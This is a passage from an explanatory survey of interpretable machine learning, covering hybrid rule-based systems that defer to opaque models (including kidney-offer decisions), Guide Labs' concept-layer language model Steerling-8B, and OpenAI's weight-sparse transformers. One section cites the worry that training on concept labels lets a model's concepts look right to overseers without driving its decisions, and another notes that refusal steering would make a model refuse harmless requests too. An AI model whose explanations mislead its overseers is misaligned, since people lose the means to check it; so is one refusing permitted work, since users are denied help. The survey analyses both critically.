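Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the experts depended on the concepts in their rules. With the transformer on the bird images, setting the ten most important concepts to zero lowered accuracy by 53%, compared with 28% and 42% for two models that used a single set of rules for all images. This is good evidence that the rules are faithful to the experts, but weaker evidence about the original network, which the experts only imitate.

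### Whether a person can read the gate

The selectors in this method are neural networks, so a reader can check the rule that an expert applied to a lesion but can't tell why the selector sent the lesion to that expert. Another expert might have given a different answer, so the explanation is incomplete even for covered cases.

Rule lists and trees avoid this problem because the conditions that produce a prediction also determine which model makes it. Schwartz and colleagues built such a tree for the 200 bird species. It uses at most eight yes-or-no questions about concepts and sends uncertain cases to an ordinary image network. It matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck whose final step has 60,000 parameters, while explaining 57% of the images. The experts covered far more images, but with the tree a reader can follow the routing as well as the label. In both systems, a network still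 has to recognise the concepts.

On tables, readable gates can achieve high coverage at little cost. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, use a short series of small trees, each of which either predicts or passes the case on, with XGBoost at the end. Allowing XGBoost at most a quarter of the cases gave these accuracies on three of their datasets:

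| Dataset | Single tree | Series of trees, then XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Bicycle rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

The method came within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets when it sent about 40% of cases to XGBoost. The paper, which Rudin co-wrote, maintains her view that a good single tree is enough for many noisy problems, but accepts that a gap remains on others.

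An opaque model looks most accurate on training cases it has partly memorised, so a gate trained on those results sends similar new cases to it, even though it may do badly on them. Heile and colleagues found that the opaque model's error on the new cases it received could be more than ten times the simple model's error on the rest. Some of that difference arose because those cases were harder. To reduce the part due to memorising, the researchers retrain the opaque model on all the data, with more weight on cases in or near the region the gate assigns to it.

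### Deciding how to offer a donated kidney

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that US teams recovered from deceased donors never reached a patient. Agencies offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while the agencies wait for someone to accept. They can place it faster by offering it out of sequence, but this bypasses patients with higher priority. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that recommends when to go out of sequence.

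The system estimates p, the probability that a patient among the first 100 on the list will accept the kidney. The penalty is 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and 0.5 for sending an easily placed one out of sequence. The expected penalties are therefore 1 − p for staying in sequence and 0.5p for leaving it, and they are equal at p = 2/3. If p is 0.6, for example, the expected penalty is 0.4 for staying and 0.3 for leaving, so the system selects the out-of-sequence option.

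Two readable models estimate p: a decision tree, and 80 rules selected from a random forest. Each rule or leaf comes with a 99% confidence interval for the acceptance rate among kidneys that fit it, calculated from data that played no part in forming the rules. A model certifies an action only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3. When several forest rules fit a kidney, all of them must certify the same action. Here are three examples, in which KDPI is a standard risk score from 0% to 100%, with lower values better:

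| Kidney | Tree's interval | Forest rules' interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDPI above 90.5%, with severe scarring and damaged blood vessels | 3–7% | 2–6% | both certify leaving the sequence |
| KDPI 27.5–43.5%, high creatinine and sodium | 56–79% | 79–88% | only the forest rules certify, in favour of staying |
| KDPI up to 41.5%, lower creatinine, some scarring | 49–71% | no rule fits | neither certifies |

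An "arbitrator" combines the results. If both models certify the same action, or if one certifies and the other abstains, it takes the certified action. If both abstain or they certify opposite actions, it defers the kidney for individual review. A person can therefore read this gate too. But certifying an action doesn't guarantee that it is right for every kidney, because the interval describes a group's average. One leaf certifies staying in sequence with an interval of 68% to 76%, so roughly a quarter of its kidneys would still be hard to place.

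Pollack and colleagues tested the system on 21,574 kidneys, with XGBoost standing in for the human reviewers:

| Who certified | Share of kidneys | Average cost, XGBoost | Average cost, arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Forest rules only | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| **All kidneys** | **100%** | **0.131** | **0.143** |

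For kidneys that both models certified, the readable rules had a cost only about 5% higher than XGBoost's. Kidneys that only one model certified make up 14% of the total but account for about two thirds of the extra cost. Deferring them as well would lower coverage from 93.5% to 79.4% and the overall cost from 0.143 to 0.135. The last 14 points of coverage therefore add almost twice as much extra cost as the first 79, so the real curve has the same shape as the invented one.

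The gate causes this pattern because it measures the readable models' certainty about a group's average, not how much better XGBoost would do. XGBoost's advantage was largest on the kidneys with one certification, but the arbitrator kept them.

At these error rates, the arbitrator would leave about 215 more hard-to-place kidneys in the queue than XGBoost and send about 70 more easy-to-place ones past the highest-priority patients. The test set also included 2,738 usable kidneys, with a KDPI below 85%, that had been thrown away. XGBoost flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement, while the arbitrator's readable rules flagged 1,920, or 159 fewer.

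Pollack and colleagues write that between 1,920 and 2,079 patients could have received these kidneys, but some flagged kidneys would still not have been accepted for transplant. The study also excluded donors whose records showed out-of-sequence placement, so it can't show how often such placement succeeds.

Readability also lets reviewers check 113 certified rules instead of thousands of separate decisions, a benefit the cost figures leave out. As a trial, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules with 20 publications it selected. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight sends kidneys with a low KDPI but very high creatinine out of sequence, although recent studies suggest such kidneys can work well after transplant. No clinician has validated the audit. Even if the agent is right about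 the medicine, reversing the rule would help only if surgeons also changed their minds, because the model predicts whether surgeons will accept a kidney.

### Who is left with the opaque model

The main objection to routing is that it leaves the hard cases, where people may most need an explanation, without a readable decision. The kidney data partly support this objection. Both readable models certified the same action for 95% of kidneys with a KDPI of 85% or more, but for only 56% of those between 70% and 85%, where the right choice is less obvious. XGBoost was right on 70% of deferred kidneys, compared with 85% of those where both readable models agreed.

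That lower accuracy weakens the argument for sending hard cases to an opaque model, but it doesn't show that a readable model should handle them. On kidneys certified by the tree alone, requiring a readable rule raised the cost by 28%. Human review is better when a system defers few enough cases for people to examine. Pollack and colleagues intend their system to work this way, but they didn't measure how well reviewers would do.

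The objection is stronger when the remaining cases go permanently to an opaque model and come disproportionately from one group. In the COMPAS example, none of the rule list's three rules applies to anyone under 24, so the random forest makes the prediction for every defendant that young. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured such gaps as the difference in coverage between the most and least covered groups. They trained four kinds of rule-based hybrid on 1,000 resampled versions of each of three datasets. The gaps were usually largest at intermediate coverage and in several cases approached 100 percentage points. With one method on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than other groups.

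Some of the routing was also arbitrary. Among hybrids with nearly equal accuracy, about half could give a person a readable decision while the others gave the same person an opaque one. Readers of the gate can see which conditions sent someone to the opaque model, but not that an equally good gate would have used different conditions.

Developers can reduce the group gaps by limiting them during training. Jabbar Zare and colleagues set a limit of five percentage points, which substantially narrowed the gaps on new COMPAS cases with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. The limit did not make individual assignments less arbitrary.

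## Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer and a residual

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models, applied the additive design inside a single network. Its model Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and splits every prediction into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. In its February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the fullest account in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), and argue that the design reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale.

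Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64. It chooses a token as follows:

1. A transformer turns the text into a hidden state h, a list of numbers for each position.
2. A small network reads h and gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an embedding, a learned list of numbers as long as h. Multiplying each embedding by its activation and adding up the results gives the known part, k.
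3. A second small network does the same for about 101,000 "discovered" concepts, which have no labels in the training data. This gives the discovered part, u.
4. Subtracting both parts from h leaves the residual, e.
5. A linear output layer gives every possible token y a score, using a list of weights W_y for that token.

Because the output layer is linear, the score splits exactly:

h = k + u + e

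score(y) = W_y · h = W_y · k + W_y · u + W_y · e

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The known part splits further into one amount per concept.

Here is an invented example with hidden states of only two numbers. The text is "The landlord kept the", and h is (2, 1). The concept "tenant-landlord legal relations" has an activation of 0.8 and the embedding (1.5, 0), so k is (1.2, 0). One discovered concept has an activation of 0.4 and the embedding (0.5, 1), so u is (0.2, 0.4). That leaves (0.6, 0.6) for e. If the output weights are (2, 1) for "deposit" and (1, 2) for "keys", the scores are:

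| | "deposit" | "keys" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Discovered concept | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Residual | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **5.0** | **4.0** |
| Probability, if these were the only tokens | 73% | 27% |

Setting only the known concept's activation to zero changes the totals to 2.6 and 2.8, so "keys" becomes slightly more likely. A person can work out this effect from the table before making the change.

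### What the residual does

The first published design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only k + u to the output layer, so anything the concepts failed to capture was lost. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026), the June version of the later report, compares both designs at about 1 billion parameters. Without the residual, concepts accounted for 100% of every prediction by construction, but the model lost enough capability that Guide Labs kept the residual.

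The residual e is whatever remains of h after subtracting k and u, so the three parts always add up to h. The output layer therefore gives every token the same score as it would if it read h directly. Once training is over, the concept layer can't make the model's ordinary predictions worse. Any drop in performance must come from training, where the extra losses and parameters could lead to a worse transformer.

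The same algebra makes the exact split less impressive, because e makes up for any change in k and u, and the split stays exact even with meaningless concepts. The bypass that Yuksekgonul and colleagues added to image classifiers has the same limitation. In the landlord example, recalculating the residual after switching off the known concept would restore the original scores of 5.0 and 4.0, so editing a concept works only if the residual stays fixed.

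If the sum also equaled h throughout training, the loss for predicting tokens would be the same whether the concepts were good or useless. Guide Labs therefore applies dropout to the residual during training, randomly setting values to zero at a rate of 10% at first and 30% in a later stage. The concepts then have to supply what the missing values would have contributed.

There is some evidence that this worked. According to Guide Labs, removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, whereas models in the earlier comparison did clearly worse without one. A residual may help the transformer learn, even if the finished model depends on it less. The difference may also be due to the benchmarks, since multiple-choice questions only require a model to rank a few answers, which is easier than giving good probabilities to every token. The test kept the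 discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how well the named ones would do alone.

### Where the named concepts come from

No existing list of concepts was large and general enough, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas. A language model wrote 10 to 15 tags for each of 44 million short passages from web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, which produced about 14 million different tags. Atlas grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final 33,732 labels range from broad topics to fine details and include about 80 for tone. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

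A study with human annotators tested whether these names make sense to people. Nine annotators shared 100 concepts between them, with typically three people rating each one. They saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with the concept's label. In 55% of their ratings they found a recognisable concept, in 27% a borderline one and in 17% mostly noise. In a second stage, eight annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

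| Name | Average fit |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

Atlas's labels did at least as well as human ones, which is good evidence that the language model wasn't just generating fluent text. But the comparison covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts, and it tested the labels on the training text, not on how Steerling-8B uses the concepts.

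### How training uses the labels

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_LM + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ L_indep

- **Language loss (L_LM):** penalises the model for giving low probability to the correct masked tokens.
- **Concept loss (L_concept):** penalises known concepts whose activations don't match the labels on a passage.
- **Reconstruction loss (L_rec):** trains the discovered part to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correct known concepts.
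- **Independence loss (L_indep):** discourages the discovered part from repeating information in the known part. It measures only linear relationships.

The labels apply to whole passages, so the concept loss needs a way to combine activations from different tokens. It uses

activation for the passage = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_T)

where a_t is the concept's activation at masked token t. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. One strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough, so this loss can't teach the model which token expresses the concept.

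For much of pretraining, Guide Labs randomly replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, partly to prevent leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond what its name describes. Guide Labs phased out the replacement in the last stage because correct labels aren't available when people use the model, but this also removed the protection against leakage.

During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjusted only the network that produces the discovered concepts. They didn't train the transformer to organise its leftover information in a readable way, so the discovered concepts had to describe that information however the transformer organised it.

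### Models with and without the concept layer

To measure the cost in performance, Guide Labs trained small models of two kinds, with and without the concept layer. One kind was autoregressive, meaning that it writes from left to right, and the other was a diffusion model like Steerling-8B. For each amount of computing, the researchers found the model size with the lowest loss and fitted a curve of the form loss = a × C^α, where C is the number of operations used in training. The June report gives these exponents:

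| Model | α | Fall in loss with ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

The fitted loss curves have different slopes. The concept models' loss falls faster, so the offset in loss shrinks over the tested range and no single number describes it. Guide Labs, however, summarises the performance penalty as a small fixed offset and, on its web page, describes the curves as having the same slope. A shrinking offset supports its main argument better than a constant one would.

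But part of the improvement comes from the smallest models being at a disadvantage. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs acknowledges that this probably makes the slopes too steep. The fits also imply that, with unlimited computing and data, a diffusion model would reach a lower loss with concepts (1.94) than without them (2.66). That limit is meant to represent the randomness of the text, which a concept layer can't reduce, so the curves aren't reliable far beyond the data.

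The paired runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as many as the largest paired run, and it has no matching model without a concept layer. Guide Labs used the small concept models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This shows that the loss of such models is fairly predictable, but it doesn't show how much lower Steerling-8B's loss would have been without the concept layer.

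Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, but a longer list would need more parameters. With the present design, a million named concepts would need about 30 times as many parameters as the current list, or roughly as many as the whole of Steerling-8B.

### Benchmark results against older models

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Five of the seven tests cover general knowledge and reasoning, and two cover mathematics. The release dates and the last column, calculated from the published scores, are additions to Guide Labs' comparison:

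| Model | Released | Computing | Average, all tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | February 2026 | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | November 2023 | 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | February 2025 | 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | November 2024 | 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | February 2024 | 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
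| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The six peers average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. It beats the two models from 2023, but without the mathematics tests it is behind all six. Guide Labs had added mathematical data in a final stage of training, which raised the model's score on one of these tests from 14% to 44%. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model, scores ten points higher overall but used about twice as much computing.

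These differences don't measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, because the models learned from different data with different methods. Guide Labs also made a training mistake unrelated to concepts. Its schedule gradually hid more of the text, up to about 80% of the tokens, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The score rose above that peak in the final stage of training, but a better schedule might have produced a stronger model.

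All the peers are at least 20 months old, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of them. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can perform roughly as well as small open models from 2023. The claim that a frontier model could have one with little loss of performance is still a prediction from much smaller runs.

### What the contribution figure counts

The announcement reports that over 84% of token-level contribution comes from the concept layer, and the June report gives 87.6% for the model after its final stage of training. The formula is

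contribution = (|W_y · k| + |W_y · u|) / (|W_y · k| + |W_y · u| + |W_y · e|)

For "deposit" in the landlord example, that is (2.4 + 0.8) / 5.0 = 64%.

The figure combines the known and discovered parts. After the final stage, each prediction uses at most 32 known concepts and 128 discovered ones, so up to four fifths of the concepts in an explanation may have no given name. People can name them afterwards by looking at the tokens they make more likely, but these names are post-hoc explanations and need testing like any other. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes discovered concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Most known concepts score between 0.35 and 0.45 on the company's measure of coherence, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for discovered ones.

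The formula also measures the size of each part, but the choice of token depends on differences between scores. Suppose the concepts add 9 to the scores of both "deposit" and "keys", while the residual adds 1 to "deposit" and subtracts 1 from "keys". The concepts contribute 90% for both tokens, but the residual alone gives "deposit" an 88% probability over "keys". Concepts that cancel each other out can also inflate their measured contribution. If the known part adds 10, the discovered part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 4, the formula gives 83%, although the total score equals the residual.

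Counting how often the chosen token changes without the residual, much as Debot and Marra do for image classifiers, would avoid both problems.

In the small runs, the contribution rose with the amount of computing, as did the other three measures that Guide Labs tracked: how well the model detects concepts, how independent the known and discovered parts are, and how well each embedding matches its label. However, the trend predicted a contribution of 91.9% for Steerling-8B, so the residual was about 50% larger than predicted.

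### Having a concept and using it

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** a concept's stated contribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes it.
- **Validity:** the model has experienced such changes in training.
- **Interpretation:** each concept's description accurately reflects what it encodes.
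- **Coverage:** the concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction.

The first two hold for any concepts, even meaningless ones, as long as the residual stays fixed during an edit, so the claim depends mainly on the last three.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training the model on concept labels. It compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", training a model on the same signal people use to check it. The concepts could then look right without affecting the model's decisions.

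The concept loss allows this because it measures how well the activations match the labels and doesn't involve the embeddings. Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 0.962. That figure would be the same if every embedding were zero and the concepts had no influence on the output.

Other evidence suggests that the embeddings have sensible effects. Guide Labs asked a language model to rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens that its embedding makes most likely. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5, even before the company trained Steerling-8B to respond to edits. So the objection is too strong if it means that the concepts do nothing.

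But a concept can influence the choice of words without being the reason for an answer. The concept layer runs after the transformer, whose layers are as opaque as those of any other language model. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises diversifying. The concepts that contribute most to one passage of the answer are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the passage well, but advice to buy the single stock might have produced much the same list, so someone checking the advice would still not know how the model arrived at it.

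Guide Labs accepts that its definition doesn't make the whole model understandable. The guarantee covers only specified questions, such as how much a concept added to a score. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble an answer, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim those passages caused the answer.

### Does changing a concept change the text?

Guide Labs' best answer to the objection is steering, or strengthening or weakening a concept to change the model's output. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. A language model scored how strongly each text expressed the concept. Steering raised the average score from 0.015 to 0.783, while the writing kept 84% of its original quality.

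The June report adds a comparison with simply naming and describing the concept in the prompt. It covers 72 concepts, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
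| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the final stage, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering works, but in the pretrained model it damaged the writing, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs concluded that pretraining had not exposed the model to such edits, so the model initially failed the company's own condition of validity. The design also helps explain the failure, because one set of weights detects a concept in the hidden state and a separate embedding adds it to the output. Inserting the embedding into the transformer therefore does not necessarily activate the detector.

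In the final stage, Guide Labs trained the model to respond to inserted concepts. In a short experiment, this raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 with almost no change in benchmark results. However, the finished model scored 1.148, no better than the pretrained model with an ordinary prompt. Steering may still be useful when users can override a prompt, but these results don't show that it gives better control than prompting.

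Guide Labs also tested steering as a safety measure. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that steering reduced harmful responses to a set of dangerous requests from 80% to 29%. One method copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the response. This would make the model refuse harmless requests too, so an operator would first have to identify the dangerous ones.

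### An outside test on medical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Steerling-8B independently. They gave it 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and looked for warnings in its answers. For each kind of hazard, they then changed the activations of the 20 most relevant known concepts. These are the results of their best setting on 132 hazards written by a physician, compared with changing 20 random concepts:

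| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between relevant and random concepts was not statistically significant. Both changes removed more correct warnings than they added. The best setting also switched the relevant concepts off, which is odd because that ought to make warnings less likely.

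This is evidence against using the concepts to correct medical errors, but the test was hard for Steerling-8B. Before any steering, the model gave warnings for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because the model generates text partly at random. Basu and colleagues also edited activations in the concept layer, whereas Guide Labs inserts embeddings into earlier transformer layers in its steering benchmark.

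Basu and colleagues explain the failure by noting that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01. This doesn't show that the concepts contribute almost nothing, as they conclude, because the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27, and Atlas would typically assign only about four to a passage. A more telling result is that the activations of relevant concepts differed by an average of only 0.002 between the hazards the model caught and those it missed, so the concepts gave little indication of why it had missed a hazard.

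The same study tested post-hoc methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. The best one added the average difference between the model's hidden states for caught and missed hazards. It corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct warnings. The researchers calculated that difference from the same cases, which probably overstates the benefit, and Qwen was better at the task to begin with. Still, on this task, a direction found after training was more useful for correcting errors than built-in concepts.

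## Language models with very few connections, and bridges to ordinary models

The concept layer in Steerling-8B sits after the transformer and leaves the transformer itself opaque. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the transformer readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which almost every connection has a weight of zero, so that a person can trace the few that remain. For some simple tasks, they could draw the whole mechanism the model used. These models need far more computation than ordinary ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one.

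### Why ordinary neurons mix meanings

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each place in the list is called a channel. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while layers of neurons process each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every neuron connects to every channel, and most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

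One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections by storing several concepts in the same units. In this invented example, two neurons store three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.0 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can test for a concept by using its row as weights and treating negative results as zero. The test for French gives 1 on French text and −0.5, so zero, on the other two. All three concepts therefore fit into two neurons as long as they rarely occur together, since a French recipe would score only 0.5 on both of its tests. But neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, so nobody could tell what it stands for by watching it alone.

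Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this mixing in a small model trained on children's stories. They trained a version in which most neurons had one clear meaning, then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of its layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

A limit on connections makes such sharing difficult, because a neuron needs many connections to read a concept that is spread over many channels.

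### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained models with a design close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Python code. Training starts with all the weights in use. After each step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer weights as the first half of training proceeds, until about one in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it one of the largest.

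The limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, so the researchers can add neurons and channels without adding connections. Each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

Even so, the whole network is too big to read, so the next step is to find the part that performs a particular task. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. They define a circuit as a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the shared list. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Their pruning method works as follows:

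1. Give every node a switch.
2. When a switch is off, replace the node's value with its average over the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input. This is called mean ablation.
3. Adjust the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

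A switch is either on or off, so it has no slope from which the program can calculate which way to move it. The program uses a smooth approximation for that calculation.

When the researchers instead removed each circuit and left the rest of the model in place, performance on the tasks fell severely. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least when judged by mean ablation.

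### Closing a quotation mark

Python strings can open with a single or a double quotation mark, and must close with the same one. The model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
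3. The head copies the other neuron's signal from that token to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

Here are invented numbers for the text `print("hello`. The head compares tokens by raising e to the power of 5 times the detector's value, and then divides by the total:

| Token | Detector | Type | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `("` | 1 | +1 | 98.7% |
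| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head copies 0.987 × (+1), or about +0.99, so the model predicts a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the result would be −0.99.

The two neurons and the attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. With so few other connections, the components can't do much else, and Gao and colleagues think someone could have worked out the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also checked the nodes on ordinary training text, where some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning.

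### Counting brackets, and fooling the model

Another task is to close a list in Python. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, and a list inside another list may need two. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

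An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. This invented version uses a threshold of 0.15:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | yes |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | no |
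| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | no |

Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them on the real model. A stray bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list twice, and lengthening a nested list made the model close it only once. Lengthening the list also worked on dense models of similar ability.

The explanation predicted mistakes that the researchers had not used to find it, and long lists caused these mistakes in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit. This is better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit or a convincing diagram. It also lets a developer learn about this weakness before anyone relies on the model.

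The short description leaves out a lot. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two values to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217, so it would be hard to find this circuit without starting from the task. They also chose three of the simplest-looking circuits to study closely and spent about a day on each. The third circuit keeps track of whether a variable is a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and later uses the name to look up the type. The researchers could only partly explain this circuit.

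### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that had about the same loss on ordinary text. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's, on average across the tasks.

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable. The researchers got both smaller circuits and a more capable model by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. More training data improved the model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

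The wider models have so far been small. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge.

The comparison at equal loss also leaves out computing, the main drawback of sparse models. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If a dense model costs $10,000 to train, a sparse one that predicts as well might cost $1 million to $10 million. In terms of the three claims in the first section, the tradeoff between performance and interpretability may be small among the best models that could exist, but it is very large at a fixed computing budget.

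Much of the inefficiency of these models comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion by other means. Scattered zeros break up the blocks, so the chip must either use the slower method or do multiplications that are mostly by zero. Training also calculates updates for all the weights, including those at zero.

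Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't close it, because the chips would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier of capability. In a forum post, the paper's first author (leogao, 2025) says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Such a model might show researchers which mechanisms to look for in stronger ones.

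Limiting how many neurons are active may be more efficient than limiting connections. In the model by Korznikov and colleagues, each layer has 8,192 neurons, but for each token only the eight most active pass on a signal. As a test of whether a neuron has a clear meaning, a language model described it and then used the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance. Circuits with a median of 12 neurons could reproduce individual predictions.

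This model needed layers eight times as wide to match the dense model's loss. Across 35 small models, keeping the loss constant while reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide. That is encouraging, but the largest of these models had five layers and was trained only on short stories for children.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

A company that already uses a dense model needs an explanation of that model, and a sparse model trained separately may work in a different way. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside bridges to an existing dense model. There is a bridge before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. It has two parts:

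- **Encoder (f):** turns the dense model's internal values at that point into values for the sparse model. It multiplies them by a matrix and keeps only the largest results.
- **Decoder (g):** turns the sparse model's values back into the dense model's, using another matrix.

Let d_i and s_i be the dense and sparse models' values at point i. Training combines four losses:

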